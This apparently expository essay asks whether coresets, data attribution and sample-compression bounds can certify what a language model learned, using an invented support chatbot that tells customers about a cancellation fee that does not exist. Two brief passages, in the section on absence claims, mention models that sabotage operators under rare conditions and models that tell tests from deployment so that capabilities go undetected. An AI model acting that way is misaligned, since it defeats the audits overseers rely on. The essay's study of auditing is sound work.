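# Can a Small Subset of Training Data Certify What a Model Learned?

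## What a subset of training data would have to prove

A language model gets its behavior from its training data, a very large amount of text that developers collect. An automatic procedure adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. An auditor who wants to know how the model behaves, for instance whether it misleads its users, could look for the answer in the training data, but there is far too much of it to read. The auditor might instead take a small subset of the data, study it or train a new model on it, and draw a conclusion about the original model. Two lines of research bear on whether this can work. One is on coresets, which are small subsets built to stand in for a whole dataset. The other is on data attribution, which means finding the training examples that caused a given behavior.

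### How training works, and why nobody reads the data

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example and low when it does well. For a language model, the loss on a passage is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, write the goal as finding the weights θ that minimize the average loss over n training examples z₁, …, zₙ:

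L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁; θ) + ℓ(z₂; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ)]

In practice, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on one batch of examples at a time. Each example contributes one of the formula's n terms. No term refers to honesty or politeness, so traits like these are by-products of fitting the examples. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave somewhat differently.

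Developers train language models in phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines pre-training as training on a massive, diverse collection of text, and post-training as later training on a target dataset that is usually narrower and often orders of magnitude smaller. Pre-training gives the model its command of language and general knowledge, and post-training can turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Many developers now add a phase of intermediate size, called mid-training, between the two.

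The Allen Institute for AI published all the training data for Olmo 3, its family of language models, so the scale of that data is known. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report a pre-training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3.87 billion documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts that mix at 23.7 terabytes and the post-training data at 180 gigabytes. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words per minute. At that speed, and using the rule of thumb that four tokens make three words, one person reading without sleep would need roughly 35,000 years for the pre-training mix and some 270 years for the post-training data. Looking at each pre-training document for just one second would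 take more than a century.

So programs read the documents, and increasingly they write them too. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents, filtered them for spam, length, repetition and language, removed duplicates until 9.7 billion remained, and used a small classifier to score the quality of the rest. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a collection of about 2.83 trillion tokens of machine-translated text in Indian languages, far more than the company used for its own model. For the twelve main languages, the same AI model translated the documents and graded the translations, which NVIDIA concedes may favor the model's own work. People reviewed only samples. These developers are unusually open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes limited and inconsistent transparency about training data across the industry.

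### Representing a dataset and finding causes

In an invented example, a shop post-trains a pre-trained language model on 100,000 past support dialogues to make a chatbot. In 50 of those dialogues, an employee told customers who wanted to cancel that they owed a cancellation fee that doesn't exist. After training, the chatbot often tells customers who want to cancel that they owe the same fee. It has acquired a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, including conditions nobody has tested. The chatbot is the target model, the one an auditor wants to make a claim about.

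A coreset is a small, often weighted, subset of a dataset on which a stated cost is close to its value on the whole dataset. The weights let one retained example count for many omitted ones. Whether a subset is a coreset depends on which cost is chosen. *Introduction to Coresets* (Jubran, Maalouf and Feldman, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants to open a shop on a straight street and measures the cost of each location by the distance to the farthest resident. However many people live there, the two residents at the ends are enough to compute this cost exactly, since one of them is always the farthest.

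A subset that works for one cost can fail for another. Suppose the cost is now the total of the squared distances to all residents. If 99 people live at position 0 and one lives at position 100, the best location is position 1, but it would be position 50 if we counted only the two end residents, with equal weight. The total depends only on the number of residents, the sum of their positions and the sum of their squared positions, and Jubran and colleagues show that at most four residents with suitable weights can reproduce it for every possible location. For some costs, no smaller subset always gives the exact value. If the residents live on a circle and the cost is the distance to the farthest one, each resident is the farthest from the location directly opposite them, so a subset that leaves anyone out can only approximate the cost.

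Machine learning researchers also use "coreset" more loosely. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that look for a subset on which a neural network trains about as well as on the full dataset. Some keep examples that cover the data evenly, while others keep those with large losses or gradients (how each example would change the weights during training). Many are heuristics, and it is often hard to do better than random sampling, though random sampling tends to do worse than other methods when more than about 90% of the data is removed. A subset that a heuristic picks for training a neural network, without a coreset theorem, is better called a selected subset. The paper formalizes the goal of selection as a low average loss on new inputs, but that average can stay the same while behavior on rare inputs changes.

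Data attribution means estimating how a model's behavior would change if given training examples were added or removed. *MAGIC* (2025) divides machine learning into choosing the data, training a model on it and measuring what the model does. An attribution method estimates the measurement directly from the choice of data. Most methods give each example a score, which, as Deng and colleagues explain, is usually positive if the example reinforces the behavior and negative if it works against it. Some methods compute these scores with formulas such as influence functions, without retraining the model. The direct check is counterfactual retraining, which means training again with some data removed or added to see what that data caused, but this requires a lot of computation.

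If the loss on each of the chatbot's training dialogues lies between 0 and 1, deleting all 50 fee dialogues changes the average loss by at most 0.0005 for any model. A random sample of 1,000 dialogues estimates that average to within about 0.03 in 95% of draws, a margin of error about sixty times the largest change the deletion could cause. In about 60% of draws, the sample contains none of the 50 dialogues, so it omits the cause of the disposition even though it represents the dataset fairly. A good attribution method would put those 50 dialogues at the top of its list, but anyone who treated the list as representative of the dataset would wrongly conclude that the shop handles only cancellations.

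Researchers treat measuring which data influenced a model and choosing data to train on as separate tasks. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a subset by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when the subset is removed. The paper tests the method on coreset selection separately from its ability to predict the effects of removing data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

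### Sufficient, necessary and representative subsets

"This subset explains the model" can mean at least three things. A subset is sufficient for a behavior if training on it produces the behavior. It is necessary if removing it from the full data removes the behavior. It is representative if it preserves a stated average, such as the average loss. None of these implies another. The chatbot example shows why if we make the crude assumption that the fee habit forms whenever the training data contains at least a threshold number of the 50 fee dialogues.

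If the threshold is 20, a subset of 20 of the 50 fee dialogues is sufficient, because training on it alone produces the habit. It is not necessary, because the 30 fee dialogues left after its removal are still enough. If the threshold is 40, the same subset is necessary but not sufficient, because neither it nor the remaining 30 reach the threshold alone. The subset does not represent the dataset in either case.

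| Subset | Sufficient for the habit | Necessary for the habit | Representative of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fee dialogues, threshold 20 | yes | no | no |
| The same 20, threshold 40 | no | yes | no |
| 1,000 random dialogues that happen to include no fee dialogue | no | no | yes, roughly |
| All 50 fee dialogues with weight 1, plus 1,000 random others with weight 99.95 each | yes | yes | yes, roughly |

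The last row might look like the auditor's ideal, but only someone who already knew which 50 dialogues to keep could have built it.

Real training has no such neat threshold, which weakens what sufficiency can show. A model trained only on 20 fee dialogues has had no examples of an honest answer to a customer who wants to cancel, while the full dataset may hold 3,000 that outweigh the 20. If the retrained model names the fee, the auditor learns that those dialogues can teach the habit, but not that the target model has it. Evidence of necessity is more informative about the target model, because the comparison run keeps the rest of the data. But it assumes that the target model has the behavior, and with only one retraining run and one seed, the auditor could mistake luck for an effect.

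The fee habit has a concentrated cause, meaning that removing a small part of the training data removes the behavior. Other habits may have a diffuse cause, a weak signal spread over much of the data. Suppose that in each of 100,000 dialogues an employee recommended one of two equally suitable plans, and picked the more expensive one 52% of the time. Even if an auditor removed 1,000 dialogues that all recommended the more expensive plan, that plan's share would fall only to about 51.5%, so there is no small subset for an attribution method to find. A random sample of 1,000 wouldn't reliably reveal the tilt toward the more expensive plan either, since its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2-point tilt. Over all 100,000 dialogues, the standard error shrinks to 0.16 points and the tilt is unmistakable.

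### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a checkable statement that a claim about a model holds under listed assumptions, up to a stated probability of error. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from the chatbot's October traffic and finds no invented fee in any of them. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, so clean a sample would turn up at most 5% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05). This supports a certificate with the following parts:

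- The claim: the chatbot rarely names a fee that does not exist. Other bad habits are not covered.
- The inputs: conversations like those of October. If the shop starts selling annual subscriptions in November, conversations about them may fall outside.
- The error allowed: up to 0.1% of conversations may still contain an invented fee.
- The probability of failure: 5%, the risk that a chatbot with a higher rate got through on a lucky sample.
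- The assumptions: the auditor drew the conversations independently and recognized every invented fee, and the shop has not changed the model since.

The allowed error and the probability of failure are easy to confuse. Drawing more conversations can lower either one, but it can't widen the range of inputs if they all come from October.

This certificate is based on the chatbot's outputs. One based on a subset of the training data would need a longer chain of reasoning, from the subset to the full dataset, then to the weights that training produced, and then to behavior on the inputs in question. A coreset theorem can supply the step from subset to dataset for a specified objective function, but it does not establish whether that function is related to the chatbot inventing fees.

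### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A presence claim is that a model has a given disposition, and an absence claim is that it lacks the disposition or shows it no more often than a stated rate. To establish that the chatbot invents fees, an auditor needs one kind of message that elicits an invented fee, and enough repetitions to rule out a fluke. The auditor can find that message through attribution scores, a tip from an employee or a guess, since anyone can confirm the result on the target model. A training subset can explain where the habit came from, but the auditor doesn't need one to establish the presence claim.

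An absence claim covers inputs that nobody has tried. Stating it as a rate makes it easier to test but allows for rare failures. Suppose the chatbot invents a fee only for customers who cancel within a day of signing up, and these make up one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 conversations will contain no invented fees about 74% of the time, and the certificate above will be true, because 0.01% is well below 0.1%. With a million conversations a month, the chatbot will still invent a fee for about 100 customers. That rate may be acceptable for an inconvenience like this, but less so for a model that sabotages its operator's work whenever a rare condition holds. Sampling also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish the two, which could let dangerous capabilities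 go undetected before deployment.

Checking the training data instead of the outputs has the same problem. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 fee dialogues, an auditor must read about 5,800 of the 100,000 at random. If 50 harmful documents were hidden among Olmo 3's 3.87 billion, the auditor would have to read the same fraction, or about 225 million documents, for the same chance. The auditor would also have to recognize a harmful document when reading it, which is plausible for an invented fee but much less so for a slight bias in recommendations. Even reading all 100,000 dialogues and finding nothing wrong would not be enough, because the pre-trained model may have learned about cancellation fees from the web before the shop trained it.

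## What coreset theorems guarantee

In a certificate built on training data, the step that mathematicians understand best is the one from the subset to the full dataset. Let θ again stand for a model's adjustable numbers, which researchers also call its parameters. Let F(θ) be the total loss over all n training examples, and let F_C(θ) be the weighted total over a subset C. The subset is a strong coreset with error ε if

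(1 − ε) · F(θ) ≤ F_C(θ) ≤ (1 + ε) · F(θ) for every θ in a stated class.

A strong coreset's guarantee holds for every θ, including one that someone picks after looking at the subset. A weak coreset, as Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff explain in *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓ_p Subspace Approximation* (2026), need only preserve the lowest possible cost or a near-best solution. An auditor needs a strong coreset because the target model's parameters come from training on the full data and may be far from the best ones for the subset.

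The condition also covers a model trained on the subset. Let θ_C be the parameters with the lowest weighted cost on the subset, and θ* those with the lowest cost on the full data. Then

F(θ_C) ≤ F_C(θ_C) / (1 − ε) ≤ F_C(θ*) / (1 − ε) ≤ F(θ*) · (1 + ε) / (1 − ε).

*Coresets for Classification* (Mai, Musco and Rao, 2021) states that, with ε = 1%, a linear classifier trained on the subset has a loss on the full data at most about 2% higher than that of the best possible linear classifier. This assumes that training finds the minimum loss on the subset, which is realistic for simple models but not for deep networks.

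### Sensitivity sampling

A uniform random sample can fail the condition badly if a few examples sometimes dominate the cost. The standard remedy is to sample those examples more often and then give them less weight:

1. For each example zᵢ, find its sensitivity sᵢ, the largest share of the total cost that it can account for at any θ. This is the maximum of ℓ(zᵢ; θ) / F(θ).
2. Add up the sensitivities to get the total sensitivity S.
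3. Draw m examples with replacement, picking zᵢ each time with probability sᵢ / S.
4. Give each drawn example the weight S / (m · sᵢ).

The weight cancels the sampling probability, so the weighted cost equals the full cost on average, at every θ. No single draw can contribute more than S/m of the full cost either, because the example's loss is at most sᵢ · F(θ) and its weight is S / (m · sᵢ). A small S therefore means that no draw can distort the total much. The number of draws that Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018), in *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, give for the general method is, up to a constant,

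m ≈ (S / ε²) · (Δ · log S + log(1/δ)),

where δ is the probability of failure and Δ measures how flexible the class of models is. Finding exact sensitivities can be as hard as the original training problem. Upper bounds on them also work, at the price of a larger sample.

In the example of the shop on a straight street, suppose 999,999 residents live at position 0 and one lives at position 100, and the cost of a location is the sum of the squared distances to the residents. If the shop is at 0, the distant resident accounts for the entire cost, so that resident's sensitivity is 1. Each of the others accounts for the largest share when the shop is at 100, where they split the cost equally, so each has a sensitivity of 1/999,999. The total sensitivity is 2, so each draw has a one-in-two chance of picking the distant resident.

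With 400 draws, that resident comes up about 200 times with a weight of 0.005 each time, and each of the other draws has a weight of about 5,000. In about 95% of samples, the distant resident is drawn between 180 and 220 times, and the weighted cost is then within 10% of the true cost at every possible location. A uniform sample of 400 would miss the distant resident 99.96% of the time. It would then estimate that a shop at position 0 has a cost of zero, when the true cost is 10,000. Four well-chosen residents could reproduce this cost exactly, but sensitivity sampling also works for costs that a few residents can't reproduce exactly.

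For some problems the resulting subsets are very small. Lin and colleagues study how to find the k-dimensional flat surface closest to a cloud of points. For several ways of adding up the distances, a subset of about k/ε² points is enough, regardless of how many points the cloud contains or how many features each point has.

### Why logistic regression has no small coreset in general

Logistic regression is one of the simplest ways to classify examples, and the last layer of a language model uses a multiclass version of it to choose the next token. Each example has a vector x of d features and a label y of +1 or −1. The model multiplies the features by parameters β, and its loss on the example is ln(1 + e^(−y·xβ)). The loss is close to zero when the example is well on the correct side of the decision boundary, and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the boundary when it is on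 the wrong side.

Even with this model, there are datasets for which every coreset fails. If n examples lie on a circle and all have the same label, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so some classifier gets only that example wrong. Multiplying this classifier's parameters by a large number raises the loss on that example and shrinks the losses on the others toward zero, so the example's share of the total loss approaches 100%. This holds for every example, so each sensitivity is close to 1 and the total sensitivity is close to n.

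Munteanu and colleagues used a communication game to prove a more general impossibility result. One player holds a string of n bits and sends a single message to a second player, who wants to learn one bit of the string. Because the first player does not know which bit, the message must contain on the order of n bits. The proof encodes the string as a logistic regression dataset so that a coreset of the dataset would let the second player recover any bit. The coreset must therefore hold about n bits. Since one point takes about log n bits to write down, some datasets in the plane need coresets of at least on the order of n / log n points, even if the coresets may use points that are not in the data.

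The same paper then introduced a measure μ of how hard a dataset is to compress, to identify datasets to which this result does not apply. For given parameters β, divide the sum of the absolute scores |xβ| over misclassified examples by the sum over correctly classified ones. μ is the largest value of this ratio over all β. It is infinite if some boundary separates the two classes perfectly. It is also large if one class is rare, because μ is at least the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. If an auditor trains a classifier to tell the invented chatbot's 50 fee dialogues from the other 99,950, μ for that dataset is at least 1,999.

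When μ is small, sublinear coresets exist, and later work has made them much smaller. Mai and colleagues sampled examples by their Lewis weights, which measure how much one example can contribute to a sum of absolute scores. The sampling probabilities don't depend on the labels or the exact loss function, so one coreset can serve several training tasks. Munteanu and Omlor further reduced the dependence on μ in 2024. The table omits constants and logarithms and sets d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

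| Result | Size grows as | Size for μ = 5 | Size for μ = 1,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munteanu and colleagues | d³μ³/ε⁴ | 1.25 billion | 80 quadrillion |
| Mai and colleagues | dμ²/ε² | 25,000 | 4 billion |
| Munteanu and Omlor | dμ/ε² | 5,000 | 2 million |

In the last column, even the best guarantee is twenty times the size of the chatbot's dataset. A cleverer algorithm can't remove the dependence on μ in general. *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (Dexter, Drineas and Khanna, 2024) proved that in the worst case, any data structure that approximates the loss, coreset or not, needs space that grows at least as fast as d · μ. An auditor can at least check the assumption, because the paper also showed how to compute μ exactly, which Munteanu and colleagues had conjectured is hard. The method is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, with twice as many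 variables as there are examples. A dataset of 100,654 examples was too large for the paper's experiments, which used a subsample of 16,384.

### What regularization buys

The impossibility proofs rely on very large parameters that make one example dominate the loss. In practice, developers often use regularization, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss. Both the full dataset's loss and the subset's loss include this penalty. Scaling up the parameters also increases the penalty, which limits any one example's share of the total.

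*On Coresets for Regularized Loss Minimization* (Curtin, Im and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the regularization penalty grows in proportion to √n, which is a common recommendation, a uniform sample of roughly d√n examples is very likely to be a strong coreset for logistic regression. That estimate leaves out large constants. With 10 features, an error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in the proof give about 174 million draws for a dataset of one million examples. The formula gives a sample smaller than the dataset only when the dataset has more than about 90 billion examples. Uniform samples did much better than this in the paper's experiments on real datasets, but an auditor who relies on those experiments has no proof that the sample is a strong coreset.

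Later papers removed the dependence on the number of features, which matters for models with billions of parameters. In these papers, the objective is the average loss plus a penalty divided by k. A larger k means a weaker penalty, and the √n recommendation corresponds to k = √n. The coresets in *No Dimensional Sampling Coresets for Classification* (Alishahi and Phillips, 2024) need about k³/ε² examples. *Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification* (Alishahi, Munteanu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to the best possible sizes, up to logarithmic factors, for several losses and penalties. For logistic regression, the size is about k/ε² if the penalty is the squared length of the parameter vector, and about k²/ε² if it is the unsquared length. With a million examples, k = √n and a 10% error, these sizes are 100,000 and 100 million examples, ignoring constants.

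For one combination they study, the ReLU loss with the squared-length penalty, sampling may not reduce the number of examples needed. The ReLU loss is zero for every correctly classified example and grows linearly for the others. Both the loss and the penalty vanish when all parameters are zero, so close to zero nothing keeps one example from dominating. Alishahi and colleagues prove that some datasets of n distinct examples then require on the order of n log n random draws, about as many as it takes to see every example at least once.

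When regularization permits small subsets, it may do so by making rare examples count for less. Suppose a million examples have a single feature and all carry the label +1. The feature is +1 for 999,950 of them and −1 for the other 50. Without a penalty, those 50 account for nearly all the loss when β is large, so a strong coreset has to represent them. With a penalty of 1,000 · β², in line with the √n recommendation, their share of the total, penalty included, peaks at about 0.8%, near β = 5.4. Deleting all 50 would still leave a strong coreset with an error of 1%. Curtin and colleagues use a larger rare group of the same kind, big enough to matter despite the penalty, to show that a uniform sample can be too small. If the sample misses that group, no choice of weights can correct for the omission.

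### Coresets inside neural networks

Several recent coreset theorems concern parts of neural networks, but the coresets often summarize something other than training data. *Data-Independent Structured Pruning of Neural Networks via Coresets* (2020) uses coresets to pick which neurons to keep in a trained network. It proves that for many common neuron types, no small coreset can keep the relative error low. A small coreset can keep the absolute error low if the inputs and the network's parameters stay within fixed bounds.

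A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens in its context. It stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. For the current token it computes a third vector, the query q, and averages the values, weighting a token with key k in proportion to e^(q·k). *Nearly Optimal Attention Coresets* (Liberty, Andoni and Kleiner, 2026) proves that a small subset of the stored pairs can reproduce this average to within ε for every query of length up to ρ, when the keys have dimension d and length at most 1. About √d · e^ρ / ε pairs are enough, apart from a slower-growing factor, and some contexts need nearly as many. If the query can be any length, no compression is possible, because a long enough query can pick out any single token. Coresets for logistic regression fail with large parameters for the same reason.

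The exponential makes the guarantee useless for the models on which anyone has measured ρ. Cohen (2026), in *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention*, tightened the bound and measured ρ for every attention head in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No head had a ρ below 24.1, where e^ρ is about 29 billion, and the contexts in the study held at most 32,000 tokens. On real heads, Cohen's construction had about the same worst-case error as a uniform sample of equal size. It beat uniform sampling only on artificial data with ρ of 4 or less, where it needed three to five times fewer pairs.

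Even a practical attention coreset wouldn't answer the auditor's question, because it summarizes the tokens in one context for a model whose parameters are already fixed. Cohen points out that when a model generates text from a compressed context, its later queries depend on what the compression kept, so a guarantee for queries fixed in advance does not cover them. Training on a subset has the same problem, because each update depends on the subset, and so does every later θ at which the subset has to be accurate. This is another reason to want the coreset condition to hold for every θ.

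### The closest results for training deep networks

*Provable Data Subset Selection For Efficient Neural Network Training* (Tukan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a coreset theorem for training data. It covers radial basis function networks, which have one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has a center and responds strongly to inputs near it and hardly at all to distant ones. The paper's basic theorem gives a strong coreset for one neuron's total response to the dataset, for every center within a distance R of the origin, provided the data lie within a distance of 1. The coreset's size grows as e^(12R²), which is about 163,000 for R = 1 and about 7 × 10²⁰ for R = 2, before other factors that depend on the number of features and on ε. Without such restrictions, the total sensitivity can be of order n, because if the data points lie far apart, a neuron centered on any one of them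 responds to almost nothing else.

The result is weaker for the network's training loss than for a single neuron. One term in the network's squared error contains positive and negative contributions that can cancel. Tukan and colleagues bound the approximation error on this term relative to the sum of the contributions' sizes, which can be much larger than the loss. Their upper bound on another term may be too high by a factor of the number of hidden neurons, and they have a matching lower bound only if no neuron has a negative output weight. They then extend the method to deep networks by assuming that a radial basis function network can approximate the deep networks' gradients. Such a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but adding neurons loosens that upper bound. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a deep network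 trained on 5% of the images using this method reached 47.3% accuracy, compared with 70.4% when trained on all of them.

*Data-Efficient Augmentation for Training Neural Networks* (2022) contains a theorem that bounds how fast the loss falls when a network trains on a weighted coreset plus slightly altered copies of its examples. The theorem assumes that the loss and the network change smoothly, that the coreset's gradient stays within a fixed distance of the full gradient, and that the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant times the loss for every setting of the parameters. This last assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, rules out any point where training could get stuck with a positive loss. The theorem therefore concerns reaching a low loss, and it does not determine which parameter setting training reaches if many have a low loss.

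Methods used in practice relax the guarantee further. *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026) starts with the goal of finding a weighted subset whose gradient matches the full gradient at all possible parameters. It calls this computation infeasible and instead compares the gradients of the network's last layer at the current parameters. This removes "for every θ" from the condition, so the selected subset no longer has a guarantee that covers all parameters.

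None of these papers proves that a small strong coreset exists for the ordinary training loss of a deep network, and the network's flexibility is a general obstacle to such a proof. If a network can fit every example but one and do arbitrarily badly on that one, whichever one it is, then every example has a sensitivity close to 1. A theorem can avoid this only by restricting the parameters or the data, and an auditor would have to check that the target model and its training data meet the restriction.

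### From preserved loss to preserved behavior

If someone did prove such a theorem for the invented shop's chatbot, with ε = 1%, it would support a claim about the chatbot's total loss on its training dialogues, which is far from a claim about invented fees. Consider two versions of the chatbot that differ only in how they treat the 50 fee dialogues. One gives the employee's false statement about the fee a probability of 90%, and the other gives it 0.1%. The loss on a passage is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the versions differ by ln 900, or about 6.8, on each of these dialogues and by 340 in total. If an average dialogue has a loss of 200, the total for 100,000 dialogues is 20 million. With a 1% error, the coreset's estimate of that total could be off by 200,000, nearly 600 times the difference between the two versions, so it might not even rank them correctly.

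Like the earlier random sample of 1,000 dialogues, a much smaller subset can pass the 1% test without any fee dialogues. One example is a subset of 10,000 dialogues drawn at random from the other 99,950, each with a weight of 10. If the loss varies between dialogues with a standard deviation of 50, the random error in the average is about 0.25% for any model chosen beforehand. Leaving out the fee dialogues adds less than 0.05% if their loss is between zero and twice the average.

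The full strong condition is harder to satisfy because it also covers models that do extremely badly on the fee dialogues. Deleting just those 50 dialogues breaks the 1% limit only for a model whose loss on them is more than about 20 times its loss on the others. If the stated class excludes such models, the condition allows the deletion. If the class includes every model that a flexible network can represent, the condition protects the 50 dialogues, but it also protects every other unusual dialogue, so the coreset can no longer be small.

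Closeness of loss also leaves open where training ends up. Consider a model with one parameter θ and 100,000 examples, each with the loss

1 + (θ² − 1)² − cθ,

where c is +0.1 for 51% of the examples and −0.1 for the other 49%. The average loss has one low point near θ = +1, at 0.998, and another near θ = −1, at 1.002. These could stand for two different habits that fit the data almost equally well. Training that starts at θ = 0 and moves downhill in small steps goes to +1, because the 51% majority tilts the slope that way.

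Suppose we draw 1,000 of these examples at random. In more than 99% of draws, the sample is a strong coreset with an error of at most 1% for every θ. Yet in about a quarter of draws, examples from the minority outnumber those from the majority, so the slope at zero has the opposite sign and training goes to −1. The resulting model's loss on the full data is only 0.4% higher than the best model's, well within the 2% that the coreset condition guarantees. An auditor who retrained on such a sample would get a nearly optimal model with the opposite behavior from the target model.

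This can happen even when the sample contains many examples of both kinds. A subset with no examples of some kind of input does not constrain the behavior on that input. A proof in *Why ReLU?* (2026) uses two possible target functions that agree on every input in a sample and differ on one input outside it. A learning procedure given only the sample must produce the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. If the input where the functions differ is as common as the fee dialogues, a random sample of 1,000 misses it about 60% of the time, as before. Any learner is therefore wrong about that input at least 30% of the time, averaged over the two targets. Assumptions about which functions are likely could improve the guess in practice, but the sample contains no evidence for them.

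The auditor could try to build a coreset for the behavior itself instead of the loss, for example by scoring 1 for each input on which the chatbot names a fee that doesn't exist and 0 otherwise. The obstacle for flexible networks remains. Suppose the class of models includes, for each input, a chatbot that invents a fee on that input alone. Its total score is 1 on the full set of inputs but 0 on any subset without that input, whatever the weights. A strong coreset would therefore have to contain every input. The auditor can avoid this by allowing a fixed error in the rate, such as 0.1 percentage points, instead of an error proportional to the rate. The result is a certificate like the one from the October conversations, which allows for rare failures.

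## Certificates of error rates built from subsets

A strong coreset has to preserve the loss of every model in a class, which is why strong coresets don't work for flexible networks. An auditor who wants to know how often one particular model fails needs only a weaker guarantee. If a fixed procedure can rebuild the model exactly from a small part of its training data, sample compression theory bounds the model's true error, which is the probability that it fails on a new input from the same distribution as its training examples.

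### Rebuilding a model from a few examples

*Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1986) describes two procedures, one that picks k examples from a sample of m and another that rebuilds a prediction rule from those k alone. The rebuilt rule must label all m examples correctly. Floyd and Warmuth illustrate this with points in a plane that are positive if they lie inside an unknown upright rectangle. The learner keeps only the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost positive points and draws the smallest upright rectangle around them. That rectangle labels every point in the sample correctly, however large the sample is.

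The proof that such a rule has a low true error takes three steps:

1. Suppose the learner had decided in advance which k positions in the sample to keep, say the first k. The rule would depend only on those, so the other m − k examples would be a fair test of it.
2. If the rule's true error is above ε, it labels all m − k of them correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)^(m−k).
3. In fact the learner looks at the data before choosing, and could have chosen any of the C(m, k) possible subsets of size k. The probability that at least one of them yields a bad rule that passes its test is at most the sum over all of them.

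The true error therefore exceeds ε with a probability below

C(m, k) · (1 − ε)^(m−k).

In the rectangle example, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four points from 1,000. The formula still gives a true error of at most 2.9% with 99% confidence. If the learner had fixed the four positions before seeing the data, and the rectangle had still labeled the other 996 points correctly, the bound would be 0.46%. The 2.9% bound is larger because it must hold for any four points the learner might choose after seeing the data.

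Littlestone and Warmuth's paper left open which classes of rules have such schemes. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Proper PAC learning is compressing* that every class of yes/no rules with constant VC dimension has a scheme of constant size. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. But the size in their proof can grow exponentially with the number of examples needed to learn the class, so the theorem is of little use for large neural networks. For those, researchers change the training procedure so that the result depends on few examples.

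### The bound term by term

The 1986 theorem counts only right and wrong answers. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2024), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, extended sample compression to losses that take any real value. The simplest form of their bound appears in a later paper by the same researchers, *Bound to Disagree* (2026). Let n be the number of training examples, k the size of the subset and h the model rebuilt from it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

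true loss of h ≤ average loss of h on the n − k omitted examples + λ · √(B / (2(n − k))),

where λ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, and

B = ln C(n, k) + ln(π²(k + 1)²/6) + ln(2√(n − k)) + ln(1/δ).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, λ is 1 and the loss is an error rate. The table gives the four parts of B for 50,000 examples, a subset of 1,000 and 99% confidence.

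| Term | What it pays for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ln C(n, k) | choosing one subset among all those of size k | 4,897.6 |
| ln(π²(k + 1)²/6) | not fixing the size k in advance | 14.3 |
| ln(2√(n − k)) | a technical step in the proof | 6.1 |
| ln(1/δ) | 99% confidence | 4.6 |

The sum is about 4,923. Dividing it by 98,000 and taking the square root gives 0.224, so the model's true error may be up to 22.4 percentage points above its error on the omitted examples. Nearly all of this gap comes from the number of possible subsets. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% would add about 0.02 percentage points.

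The square root makes the formula easy to read, but it gives a higher limit than necessary when errors are rare. If the rebuilt model makes no errors on the other 49,000 examples, the 1986 formula and the corresponding exact formula in *Sample Compression Unleashed* both give a limit of 9.5%, which is still a weak certificate for a model with a perfect record.

Unlike the coreset theorems, these formulas contain neither the number of parameters nor a limit on the parameters' size. They also let the auditor choose what counts as an error. For the shop's chatbot, the auditor could count each invented fee as an error. The certificate would then bound how often the chatbot invents fees, instead of relying on the training loss to reflect that behavior.

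### Pick-To-Learn

Ordinary neural network training uses every example, so nobody can rebuild the result from a few of them. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, wrap a loop around any training method to give it this property:

1. Start with an initial model and an empty subset.
2. Compute the model's loss on every example outside the subset, and find the example with the highest loss.
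3. If that loss is below a chosen threshold, stop. In a task with two labels, the natural threshold is the loss at which the model gives the right label a probability of 50%.
4. Otherwise add the example to the subset, train on the subset and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, the model handles every omitted example correctly. Rerunning the loop without some or all of the omitted examples would produce the same model, because none of them was the worst at any step. This property, called preference or stability in the literature, permits a much better bound than one obtained by summing over all possible subsets.

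To see why, suppose we draw n + 1 examples at random and run Pick-To-Learn on all of them. If it picks k, the chance that the last example drawn is among them is k/(n + 1), since the order of drawing makes no difference. If the last example is not among them, a run without it would have given the same model, and that model gets the example right. The average error on a new example is therefore at most about the fraction of the data the algorithm picks.

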